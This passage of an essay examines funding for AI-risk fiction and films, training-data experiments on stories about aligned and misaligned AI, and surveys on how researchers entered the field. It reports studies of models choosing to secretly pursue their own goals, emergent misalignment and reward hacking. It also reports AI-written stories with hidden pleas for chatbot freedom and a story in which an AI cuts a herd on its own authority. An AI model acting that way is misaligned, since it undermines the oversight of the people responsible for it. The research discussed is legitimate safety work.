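| Rational Animations | 2024 | Open Philanthropy | About $1,495,000 over two years |
| Superintelligence Imagined | 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $70,000 |
| Keep the Future Human contest | 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over $100,000 |
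| AI Narrative Project | 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 |

Using the reduced figure for 2024, the studio's grants come to about $2.78 million, roughly 16 times the prize money in the two contests. The money covered films on rationality and effective altruism as well as AI, and many of the films explain ideas without telling a story. Some are close to campaigning. In May 2025 the studio's head writer, who uses the pseudonym Writer, posted a video that the studio had made with the campaign group ControlAI. Rational Animations has since advertised for independent board members, explaining that its three directors were all staff and that two of them were a couple.

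Donors who fund screen projects have mostly backed documentaries. Manifund has listed *Making God*, a documentary for a non-technical public about the risks of AI, alongside a stage musical called *Out of This Box*. The Sloan Foundation's *Metropole Film Board, Inc* (2025) is a grant to develop a five-hour series about AI, with both "hope" and "hype" in its title. Who Let The Docs Out, a new filmmakers' nonprofit, offered $8,000 grants in spring 2026 for early research on documentary features. It complained that AI safety had recruited engineers and policy experts but not storytellers, and thought that fiction films about AI were everywhere while moving documentaries about the real technology were rare.

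Commercial companies are interested too. Focus Features is behind *The AI Doc*, which Reed (2026), in *SXSW Review*, gave three and a half stars out of five. Plausible Studios, a writers' collective with experience in AI research, forecasting and journalism, is developing film and television drama about AI and advises other productions. If studios will pay for films like these anyway, a donor's money may add more by supporting research or accuracy than by funding production.

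### Advocacy with a plot

Much of this work is advocacy, and calling it storytelling can hide that. The clearest case is the 2025 contest, which paid entrants to spread one man's policy proposals and let him help choose the winners. Someone who later plays one of the games may not know that its designer was working from an essay.

The sponsors' main answer is that they are open about what they want. The institute requires every creator in its accelerator to disclose its support in a way that suits the platform. Duleba wrote that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, so MIRI says bluntly that it wants to shut down frontier AI development. It hires writers who can limit themselves to valid arguments. Writing this way for a general audience has proved hard. Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the staff made many false starts trying to be both approachable and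 precise, and disagreed so much about what audiences would understand that they began testing messages on people.

Disclosure is a good answer to the charge of deception, but it doesn't make a story balanced, because viewers learn who paid without learning which conclusions the brief required. Even the counterarguments on the 2024 reading list were there partly to help entrants persuade skeptical audiences. Sponsors with other views also steer their writers, as the Stanford workshop that Levent described did by banning scenes about AI as a threat. A sponsor who wanted to inform people rather than persuade them could let outsiders judge the entries, publish the brief next to each winner, and give a prize to the best story that disagrees with the sponsor.

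### Who would do the research?

A worried public doesn't supply research talent. A million people could understand *Writing Doom* without any of them learning how to examine the inside of an AI system. The money for the film or its distribution could have gone to people who already know how. The grants to Rational Animations alone would have paid for more than 90 grants of $30,000, the amount the Long-Term Future Fund gave to individual researchers in 2019, though $30,000 would not support a researcher for long today.

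In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for outreach that would enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. It gave a similar reason for its 2023 grant for those animations, which wasn't mainly meant to change public opinion. By that standard, a film could reach a huge audience and still fail if no viewers joined the work. Funders who want researchers may not want to pay for public persuasion. At the end of its first year under the new strategy, MIRI (2024) didn't know how many donors to its alignment research would also support its communications.

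MIRI would reply that there isn't enough time. If a superintelligence could arrive before researchers know how to align it, recruiting a few more researchers won't help, whereas a halt would give the existing ones longer to work. For fiction to bring about a halt, viewers have to understand the danger, care enough to say so, and be numerous enough for lawmakers to notice, and then several rival governments have to agree. Any of these steps could fail, and a sponsor who counts only viewers won't find out which one did.

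Even if persuading the public led to a pause in AI development, someone would still have to do research during it. The writers in Shepherd's *Writing Doom* settle on a season about a pause partly because it would let researchers try to understand the AI's "brain". A longer pause would make recruitment more valuable, because a student who took up the subject now could finish training before the pause ended. Some of these students may already be watching. Pluimers (2025), a programmer who blogged about the film a year after its release, quoted some comments he found interesting. In one, a machine learning undergraduate said the film "really hits hard" because people know so little about what goes on inside a model.

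## The case for commissioning stories that AI systems will learn from

Films and contests for the public are supposed to change people, who may then change how companies build AI. Sponsors who pay for stories as training data hope to change the AI systems directly, so they care little whether any human reads the stories.

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in its training text, and a chatbot is such a model playing the part of an AI assistant. If the model bases that part on stories in which AI systems betray people, decades of such stories, written as warnings, may be making AI worse. People who worry about this call it hyperstition, an idea that helps make itself true. *Machining Friction*, an essay by an educator who experiments with AI fiction, traces the word to the writer Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit.

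Supporters of these commissions want to use the same mechanism for good. LessWrong's page *Aligned AI role model fiction* explains that the role models for a well-aligned AI have to be fictional, because such an AI would be far more selfless than any real person and none exists yet. Once a model has learned from enough of these characters, a short prompt should make it reproduce their whole pattern of behavior.

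A major advantage of writing fiction for AI systems rather than for people is that researchers can measure its effect directly. A laboratory can train two models that differ only in the stories they learned from and compare them, but nobody can find out what an alignment researcher who loved HPMOR would have done without it.

### Five thousand novels

Aaron Silverbook, who co-founded the small publishing project Hyperstition AI, guessed in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that a training set of about a trillion words contains a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of it. That leaves 300 million words about good AI. A model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so he thought he could double that supply for about $7,000. He admitted that any alignment strategy that depends on the internet being nice is "already doomed",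 but he wanted to try it at that price.

Scott Alexander gave him $5,000 for computing costs, through the grants program that had declined to fund copies of HPMOR for students in Bangalore. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander explained that he had helped write a skeptical post about hyperstition. The post ended with a suggestion he had thought was a joke, that if the critics were right, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve alignment.

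Silverbook explained in *Silicon Morality Plays* that the novels reuse old plots because models are bad at stopping at the right point and lose track of plot threads. Alexander's readers sent in about 200 ideas, but most didn't give the model enough of a beginning, middle and end. Silverbook got about 2,000 outlines by asking chatbots to summarize popular out-of-copyright books, took another 3,000 from a collection of plot summaries, and added three random storytelling devices to each. In one of the resulting novels, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil.

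Silverbook put about 5,000 novels on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so that anyone could download and train models on them, but it was unclear whether any developer would. When Alexander announced the grant, he wrote that they were still working out how to get the books into training sets.

### Training models on different examples

The most direct test of the premise comes from Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, England. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several language models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The models are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then from another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

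One model learned from ordinary text. For another, the team removed about 9% of the web text by cutting documents about AI and documents that mentioned other intelligent nonhumans negatively. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

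The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The team had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. It wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those test whether the lesson carries over to new situations.

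The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column covers the article questions after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. For that column, each model had a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model learned from | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
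| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI, added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI, added only at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

What a model learned about AI clearly affected its answers, and adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The evidence that frightening stories do harm is weaker. Extra examples of bad behavior, spread throughout training, made the model only slightly worse before post-training, and afterward it did better than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later. But the same kind of material did lasting damage when it came at the very end.

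This should reassure people who pay for films like *Writing Doom*. They don't have to stop warning the public to protect the next model, because a developer can add good examples afterward. Even the good examples in the experiment often described an AI that considered the harmful action before rejecting it.

The results are less encouraging for the original plan of flooding the internet. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text, over 30 times the share that 300 million words would have in Silverbook's trillion. But the models in the last two rows needed only about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, because they got it in a short extra stage at the end of training. A sponsor could easily commission that much, but only a developer can decide when a model learns from it. Some developers are at least studying this kind of training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*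 (2026) cites reports on it that OpenAI published in March 2026 and Anthropic in May.

The experiment also has serious limits. It tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools, and the team could afford only one training run for each version. The models that learned from good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents also failed to prevent it when the narrow behavior was reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score.

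### Why the novels did worse

Most of the documents in that experiment weren't stories. They included passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. When Geodesic tried actual fiction during midtraining, the results were disappointing.

The team tested two collections. One contained 5,219 retold classics like the new *Huckleberry Finn*, about 880 million tokens in total. The other contained 28,872 short stories about angelic beings with an invented name. Silverbook had generated 40,000 stories of this kind to test an idea from Alex Turner, one of the alignment researchers the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2019. Existing stories have given the word "AI" a bad reputation that a made-up word doesn't have. A developer could therefore train a model on stories in which these beings are always good, then tell the model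 that it is one of them.

Both collections did far worse than the targeted documents, and Tice and colleagues called the results negative. Silverbook, in *Special Persona Training*, called them "mildly positive", because a model trained on the angel stories and told that it was an angel gave better answers than the ordinary model. But the team had also removed the AI documents from that model's training text, which by itself had cut misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the removal.

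Tice and colleagues offered several explanations. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, while an article about an AI's decision is almost entirely about that decision. The articles also described the same situations as many of the test questions. And a model this small may be unable to apply what it learns from a story about a kindly companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor. It would be fairer to compare stories and articles about the same situations.

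Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction. He suspected that his stories were already far too repetitive for people to enjoy but would need to be much more repetitive to train a model well. Babies seem to prefer very simple, repetitive plots, so he proposed trying an AI version of CocoMelon, a cartoon for toddlers.

*Story Imprinting* (2026), whose stories are only 500 to 1,000 words long and have no real plot, provides some support for this. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (gave the finished model some extra training) on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful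 advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

All the characters in these stories are human, but the model learned more from some than from others. In another experiment, the researchers gave helpful advisers one odd habit, such as mentioning bees, and dismissive advisers another. The Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 picked up the helpful advisers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive advisers' about 10%. A sponsor who wants to influence a chatbot should therefore write heroes who sound like chatbots, though this would probably make the fiction worse. The models were trained on these stories last, so the experiments can't show whether a novel on the web would have a similar effect.

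Researchers who need training stories now write strict briefs for the models that produce them. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the researchers asked for an AI character who sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. A model then rewrote each draft to fit a document describing good conduct, and the researchers threw out any story that scored below 8 out of 10 for consistency or quality.

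### A contest for better machine fiction

Silverbook had thought the best of his methods could make a novel "nearly enjoyable to read". In spring 2026, Hyperstition AI held the Unslop contest to see whether anyone could do better. "Slop" is the usual insult for careless machine-made text. *Machining Friction* quotes the call for entries, which began "Right now AI fiction sucks".

Unlike the earlier contests for human readers, this one required AI systems to write the stories. Applicants first had to explain what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. The first round eliminated a hundred of them and the second eliminated more. The organizers bought each semi-finalist a subscription to Claude or another model and gave them until April 30 to build a system that could write a story of less than 10,000 words, which nobody was allowed to edit.

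*Machining Friction*, a semi-finalist essay by an educator, argues that the problem with AI fiction is that it is usually just fine. Almost any sentence, character or plot turn can be replaced with another, and the story works just as well. The essay proposes a system that would deliberately waste computing power by reworking earlier sentences until they could no longer be replaced.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and helped write up the results, keeps the entries in the *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory*. The six finalists were *Capacity*, *The Tallyman*, *Exact Change*, *A Short Week*, *The June* and a collection called *Forest Plays*. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* found the stories better than slop but not especially good, and added that much human fiction is no better. Gwern did not regret reading the best entries and thought careful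 editing could make them worth rereading.

### Messages nobody ordered

Gwern found it more interesting that many of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless they are and why people should give them more freedom. Most of the judges hadn't noticed this while reading the semi-finalists, according to remarks quoted by the user networked in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. The pattern appeared even in stories that seemed unrelated to AI, including one about an elf who struggles to do what other elves do naturally.

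Gwern's main example was *The Tallyman*, a story about a creature that collects debts. The creature speaks politely, like a clerk, must obey fixed rules, and falls for a clever argument about those rules, much as a chatbot can. It also seems to regret that it can't take less than it is owed. Gwern read the story as a case for giving AI systems good values and room for judgment rather than tighter rules.

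Other readers on the forum weren't convinced. One found no allegory and said Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half of the same stories. Another agreed that the creature stood for an AI but couldn't find the moral. A blind test would help, in which readers who don't know the theory see these stories mixed with human-written ones on similar subjects and mark any that seem to be about AI.

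If Gwern is right, a sponsor who orders machine-written stories with a particular message may get a second message that the sponsor's judges overlook. The risk is greater when the stories are used to train a model, because hints that people miss can still affect it. Nobody is likely to read 5,000 novels closely enough to catch such hints. In another of the *Story Imprinting* experiments, the advisers gave good help with spreadsheets and never complained, but the narration described body language that hinted they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration.

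### Stories on behalf of animals

The same method can serve other causes. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, and Sentient Futures, a nonprofit concerned with animals and digital minds, ran a competition called Hyperstition for Good to encourage future AI systems to give moral weight to animals and to any digital minds that can suffer. Their announcement, *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, offered $5,000 in prizes. Entrants typed an idea into a website, which generated an essay or story about an AI protecting nonhumans. The organizers planned to offer the texts directly to AI laboratories for midtraining, which is more promising than leaving them on the web.

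Six entries won prizes. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures' *Selected Stories* collects them as a dataset, which anyone has been licensed to use since an embargo ended on June 1. *Hyperstition for Good winner the uncertainty log* was "almost entirely Claude", according to the entrant who posted it. In the story, an inspector visits a French goat farm managed by an AI called BERGER. The farm is licensed for 340 goats but keeps 112, because BERGER can't be 95% confident that additional goats would be happy. BERGER also keeps a long log of things it doesn't know, including whether it should be the one making these decisions.

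Alignment researchers would like to see BERGER's self-doubt in a real system. But BERGER has also cut the herd by two-thirds, apparently on its own authority, while the only human on the farm shows visitors around and serves lunch. The inspector decides to give it the highest rating. A sponsor who cares mostly about animals may be happy for a model to learn from this story, but one who worries about losing control of AI probably wouldn't be.

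CaML has some evidence that its general approach works. CaML's *Our Research* reports that a model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 11 percentage points higher on a test of harm to animals than one trained on similar documents about urban density. The model also became more compassionate toward humans, and this effect lasted through further training. It's harder to know whether the competition chose the right texts. The website scored each piece by how strongly it activated a pattern associated with compassion inside a small language model, and the announcement promised prizes for high scores. Contreras Malagón, an independent researcher, tried some of the texts on three existing AI systems and found that the highest-scoring texts had the least effect on behavior. This didn't test the effect of training on the texts, but it's a good reason to check the scores before spending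 money based on them.

Sponsors may also change a model's opinions on issues they never meant to influence. In *Story Imprinting*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories in which some characters argued for helping people alive today and others for protecting future generations. Neither side had an advantage, but when the model had to choose between two fictional charities, its probability of picking the one for future generations rose from 16% to 69%. Viewers of a sponsored video can see who paid for it, but someone who asks a chatbot where to give money won't know that commissioned stories influenced the answer unless the developer discloses it.

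## How many researchers came in through fiction?

Most of the evidence on recruitment comes from asking people who work on AI risk how they entered the field. Judging by their answers, Yudkowsky's writing strongly influenced dozens of them, and HPMOR was the first step for at least a few. This is far from showing that fiction brought in most of the field. No researcher seems to have publicly said that a contest story or a funded fiction film led them into the field, though most of these works are too recent for that to mean much.

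### The 2020 survey

The most detailed evidence is six years old. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or might go on to do, what it considered the most important work for protecting humanity's long-term future. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, even though the form probably took most people around three hours. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, published the results in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021).

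Most of the respondents had been recommended by well-connected advisers as people with unusually promising careers who had come to the advisers' notice since mid-2017, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. As a test of whether someone was promising enough, Open Philanthropy suggested that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep that person from being magically barred from the field forever. Many of the people who passed worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism movement, and a good number hadn't decided.

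Rose asked each person to give a short "origin story" and to say how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, such as LessWrong's writing on rationality or Bostrom's on threats to humanity's survival. Rose then read each answer and tagged it with the source of that first exposure. About 15% of answers got more than one tag, because the person couldn't say which source came first or had found two separately at around the same time.

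HPMOR was difficult to tag because people often hear of a novel from a friend. If a friend casually recommended it and the person loved it, finished it and started spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy counted the person as coming in through HPMOR. It used the tag for personal contact only when the friend had contributed a lot more than a recommendation. Rose reasoned that anyone could have recommended the novel but nothing could have replaced it, and conceded that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent". Crediting the friend instead would yield fewer HPMOR recruits from the same answers.

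Personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 first exposures (36%). Under the stricter rule, its share fell to about 26%, but it was still the most common tag, so HPMOR's share must have been below 26%. HPMOR and LessWrong each accounted for a somewhat larger share here than in the 2020 EA Survey, which was open to the whole movement and had about ten times as many respondents. This fits Habryka's impression that HPMOR readers were common among the people he rated most highly, but it may also reflect whom the advisers happened to know.

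A first exposure may have had little effect on what someone did later, so Rose also asked how much 34 organizations, pieces of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered each respondent in doing good. Rose reports that organizations got 60–70% of the credit, written and other content 20–30%, and local groups and discussion sites 10–20%. When a separate question let respondents name individuals they had dealt with directly, those individuals got 30% and content only about 15%.

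Yudkowsky's works were among the few items that scored near the top on every measure of influence Rose used, along with Bostrom's, Singer's and several organizations. But Yudkowsky's works include the Sequences as well as HPMOR. Joseph, for example, went from the novel to his other writing, and a reader like her could truthfully credit "Yudkowsky" without knowing which of his works had influenced her.

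### A newer count

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works there on grants to bring people into the field, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at AI safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their current career path, without being given options to choose from. The table shows some of their answers.

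| Influence | People who listed it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| ESPR (summer program) | 7 | 2% |
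| MATS (research training program) | 6 | 2% |

More than twice as many people listed Yudkowsky's writing as listed any other author's, 13 years after HPMOR began. That count covers all his writing, so it only sets an upper limit on the novel's share. If half of the 37 people who listed him were thinking mainly of HPMOR, they would make up between 5% and 6% of the respondents. Not all respondents were researchers in the relevant sense, since the survey included people who run programs or work on policy.

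Bergal warned that respondents might have thought first of projects that Coefficient Giving had funded, because they knew who was asking. That would favor university groups and conferences over a novel that no funder had commissioned. Coefficient Giving had also found some of the respondents through the organizations that run such programs, which would favor the programs too. The table may therefore understate Yudkowsky's influence.

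Where a survey's respondents come from can affect its results more than its questions do. In early 2021, the group AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field. One of its former staff, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of the responses that half had come from the audience of Robert Miles, a YouTuber whom the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. If the group had asked how people came to care about AI, Miles would probably have looked like the main route into the field. A survey advertised mostly on LessWrong would overstate HPMOR's influence in the same way.

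The route through HPMOR has probably become less typical since these surveys. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter it directly. LessWrong has also become a much less common introduction to effective altruism than it was in 2014.

### Two readers who became insiders

Bergal also asked several people whose work seemed valuable to describe how they got into it. Two of the nine published accounts mention HPMOR, but this isn't a recruitment rate because Bergal chose whom to ask. The novel mattered in different ways in the two accounts.

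Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read HPMOR at 14 and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, one of the summer programs that Habryka had hoped would take in olympiad contestants who liked the book. He then made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge University, but he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more. He nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, then decided to spend a year on internships in AI safety. By the end of that year he had met people in the field and could see himself working in it.

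The novel came first, and much of what followed could have depended on it. But the internships came roughly seven years later, and he might have gone into finance if any of several people had not intervened.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, also read HPMOR in high school. He ranked it fourth among his influences, behind his university's effective altruism group, Toby Ord's nonfiction book *The Precipice* and a workshop in Berkeley. He credited the novel with introducing him to LessWrong and to "heroic responsibility", the idea that someone who wants a problem solved can't just do their assigned part and leave the rest to others. He began to expect AGI soon only when he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. HPMOR may have made him more receptive, but *The Precipice* convinced him to work on AI.

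Two of the other accounts begin with a student being given a nonfiction book that argues openly that AI could be dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, got a copy of *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard. These accounts give some support to the critic of the 2019 olympiad plan who thought other books would be more relevant, although both students also met people who encouraged them.

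### Whom the surveys left out

Rose described the 2020 data as mostly about success stories. Someone who read HPMOR, spent a year on LessWrong and then became a doctor would not have received an invitation to the survey. Their absence doesn't affect a count of recruits, but it means the survey can't be used to calculate how often readers become recruits.

Some readers may also have disliked what they found and left. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for items associated with the rationalist community than for others, even where the overall effect was strongly positive. These respondents had stayed in or near the field, so anyone whom HPMOR or its admirers had put off completely would be missing. A full account of the novel's effect would have to subtract the unknown number of people who might otherwise have joined.

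But the method also left out some of the novel's most likely successes. Open Philanthropy wanted people whose careers had begun to look promising since mid-2017. A student who read the opening chapters in 2010, joined MIRI in 2013 and was well known by 2016 would usually not have qualified. The field was so small then that a few such readers could have made up a large part of it. The survey mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018, so it is a poor guide to the years when HPMOR could have mattered most.

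Memory is another difficulty, because a long novel read at 14 is easier to remember, and makes a better story, than a series of emails from a student group. Open Philanthropy found signs that people's accounts of what influenced them were unstable. Respondents first named their main influences freely, then chose the most important ones from the list of 34. Of the 50 respondents Rose looked at closely, about 20% chose an influence from the list that they hadn't named earlier over one that they had. Rose suspected that some people, when faced with a list, had answered the easier question of which organizations they liked.

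### How many would have come anyway?

Some of the people who credit HPMOR, perhaps including Joseph, might have found LessWrong or a university group without it. In 13 of the 217 origin stories (6%), people described discovering two parts of the community independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell. These people had a second way in if the first had failed. Rose thought the real share was much higher, because the survey hadn't asked about independent discoveries.

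Evidence on the other side comes from Vael Gates, a researcher who interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers for a project reported in 2022 and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. A talented student could then train in machine learning and work in it for years without encountering the subject. A novel that led readers to alignment in 2012 therefore gave them an introduction that an ordinary career in computing often didn't.

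Fiction has less to offer as a recruiting tool now. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's growth to advanced language models, which made people far more interested in AI generally. It also argues that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment, and cites a survey in which Coefficient Giving found that 60% of respondents named a program or organization it had funded among their top influences. 80,000 Hours came second on that list, so it has an interest in the conclusion. If language models are bringing in people who would once have needed a book or a student group, a story published today makes a difference only if it reaches someone who would have missed the subject despite the news.

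Many influences probably bring people in sooner without changing where they end up. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a fellowship and a grant had made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have got there eventually. The value of this depends on how much time it saves. Suppose that 100 researchers credit a novel with bringing them into the field, and each will work in it for 20 years. If 20 of them would never have come otherwise and the other 80 would have arrived two years later, the novel has added 400 years of work from the first 20 and 160 from the rest. That is a large contribution, but it is only 28% of the 2,000 years that a simple count of recruits would suggest. (These figures are invented.)

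To estimate how many researchers came in through fiction, we would need to know what happened to similar people who never read the story. Open Philanthropy did ask respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect if one of their main influences hadn't happened. The question is sensible, but respondents can only guess at the answer. The 1,500 Russian olympiad winners in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* don't provide a comparison either, because everyone on the list received the book.

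The cleanest method would be to offer a story to a random half of a group and follow everyone for several years, but the group would have to be very large. If one reader in 5,000 became a researcher because of the story, giving it to 25,000 people would produce only about five additional recruits, and the sponsor would also have to track 25,000 people who didn't get it. A smaller trial could measure an earlier step, such as whether readers sign up for an introductory course. That would be useful to know, although most people who take a course never become researchers.

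Training programs could collect better evidence at much lower cost. MATS and BlueDot Impact could ask every applicant which books, stories and films had influenced them, and what they would do if the program turned them down. Applicants would answer before anyone knew who would succeed, while the influence was still fairly recent. Years later, the programs could check whether people who mentioned fiction were more likely to stay. They still wouldn't know what applicants would have done without the story, but they would have answers from people who later left.

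### Too early for most commissioned work

No commissioned story or fiction film appears in Bergal's table or in any of the nine accounts. But the survey was unlikely to detect one, because it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. The table also includes only common answers, the rarest of which came from five people. A prize-winning story could have changed the careers of two or three respondents without appearing in the table.

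The 2020 survey gives a rough idea of how long recruitment takes. Half of the respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas by 2015, at a median age of 20, and Rose estimated that it often took two to four years before they were doing enough for an adviser to recommend them. Gertler announced the winners of the 2021 writing contest on December 26, 2021. By Rose's estimate, a reader who found one of those stories right away would have reached that point between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. For Ngo's golem story and the podcast about the worldbuilding winners, both from autumn 2023, the period is autumn 2025 to autumn 2027. For *Writing Doom*, it began in October 2026 and will end in October 2028.

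As of December 2026, only the 2021 contest has had the full four years. Its best-paid works were mostly about other subjects, so they were unlikely to draw many people into alignment research.

The delay may be shorter today, because newcomers have far more courses, fellowships and jobs to choose from than they did in 2015. According to one reply under Bergal's post, some university students start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved, and according to another, so do some high school students. But younger readers can still take much longer. Someone who read Ngo's story at 14, the age at which Nanda read HPMOR, would now be about 17, and on Nanda's timetable would reach a first internship around 2030.

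Robert Miles's videos are the closest thing paid media has to a recruitment success. Bergal lists them among the content that has tended to influence careers, and his audience may have supplied half the answers to the 2021 survey. But the videos aren't fiction, and some of that audience may have found him before he had any grant. The nearest to fiction among the recent popular works on Bergal's list is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month scenario. Bergal mentions it for its popularity, not for any known recruits.

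### How many readers does one recruit take?

Even after enough time has passed, a story with few readers may have recruited no researchers, however good it is. Suppose one HPMOR reader in 5,000 became an AI safety researcher because of the book. Nobody has measured this rate, but it isn't absurd. If the novel has had 300,000 readers, which would fit Habryka's estimate of hundreds of thousands, it would have produced 60 researchers.

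Suppose a contest story is as effective per reader as HPMOR, and 2,000 people read it. The expected number of recruits is 2,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.4, and the chance that none of the readers becomes a researcher is about 67%. Anyone who took a lack of recruits to mean that a story was less effective per reader than HPMOR would be wrong about two out of every three such stories.

The table shows how the result changes with both numbers. Each cell gives the expected number of recruits, then the chance of recruiting no one. All the rates are illustrative.

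| Readers who become researchers | 500 readers | 2,000 readers | 20,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 (61%) | 2 (14%) | 20 (almost 0%) |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 (90%) | 0.4 (67%) | 4 (2%) |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.025 (98%) | 0.1 (90%) | 1 (37%) |

A story with 500 readers would probably recruit no one, even if it were five times as effective as HPMOR. If a story with 20,000 readers recruited no one, that would suggest it was less effective than HPMOR, because an equally effective story would almost certainly have recruited at least one person. A story a quarter as effective could still easily have recruited no one.

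Some recruits will also go unnoticed. If surveys reach a third of new researchers, and half of those remember to mention the story, only one recruit in six will be counted. The story with 2,000 readers would then have about a 94% chance of no known recruits, even if it recruited readers at the same rate as HPMOR. It would need about 90,000 readers to reduce that chance to 5%.

A sponsor can't solve this problem by adding up the readers of many stories. If 15 winning stories each have 2,000 readers, the total could be anywhere from 2,000 to 30,000 people, depending on how much the audiences overlap. For stories on the same forum, it is likely to be much closer to 2,000.

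This arithmetic shows why the comparison is unfair to contest stories, but it gives no reason to think that they recruit as well per reader as HPMOR. Assuming that they do is generous, because HPMOR takes far longer to read. At 250 words a minute, it takes about 44 hours, while a story of 6,000 words, the most that the AI Fables judges would read, takes 24 minutes. If effectiveness is proportional to reading time, the short story should be about 110 times less effective per reader, and 2,000 readers would produce 0.004 recruits instead of 0.4. Reading time can't be all that matters, since a short story may lead a curious reader to the rest of an author's work. But Nanda and Kidd both described HPMOR as an introduction to a whole body of ideas, and few people could get that from a single fable.

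Films are easier to judge because they can reach far more people. At one recruit per 5,000 viewers, a film with a million viewers would bring in 200 researchers. Even if surveys identified only one in six of them, that would be about 33 people. If a good survey in 2029 found nobody who named such a film, its sponsor could no longer blame a small audience or a long delay. The film's recruitment rate would have been far lower than the one assumed here for HPMOR.

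## Did commissioned stories reach beyond people who already agreed?

A story can change the minds only of people who don't already agree with it, so an audience's makeup matters as much as its size. A contest affects its entrants, its few winners, and whoever reads or watches the results. Critics usually point to the winners, whose names are public, but an insider can write for outsiders, as Yudkowsky did when he published HPMOR as fan fiction.

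### The winners

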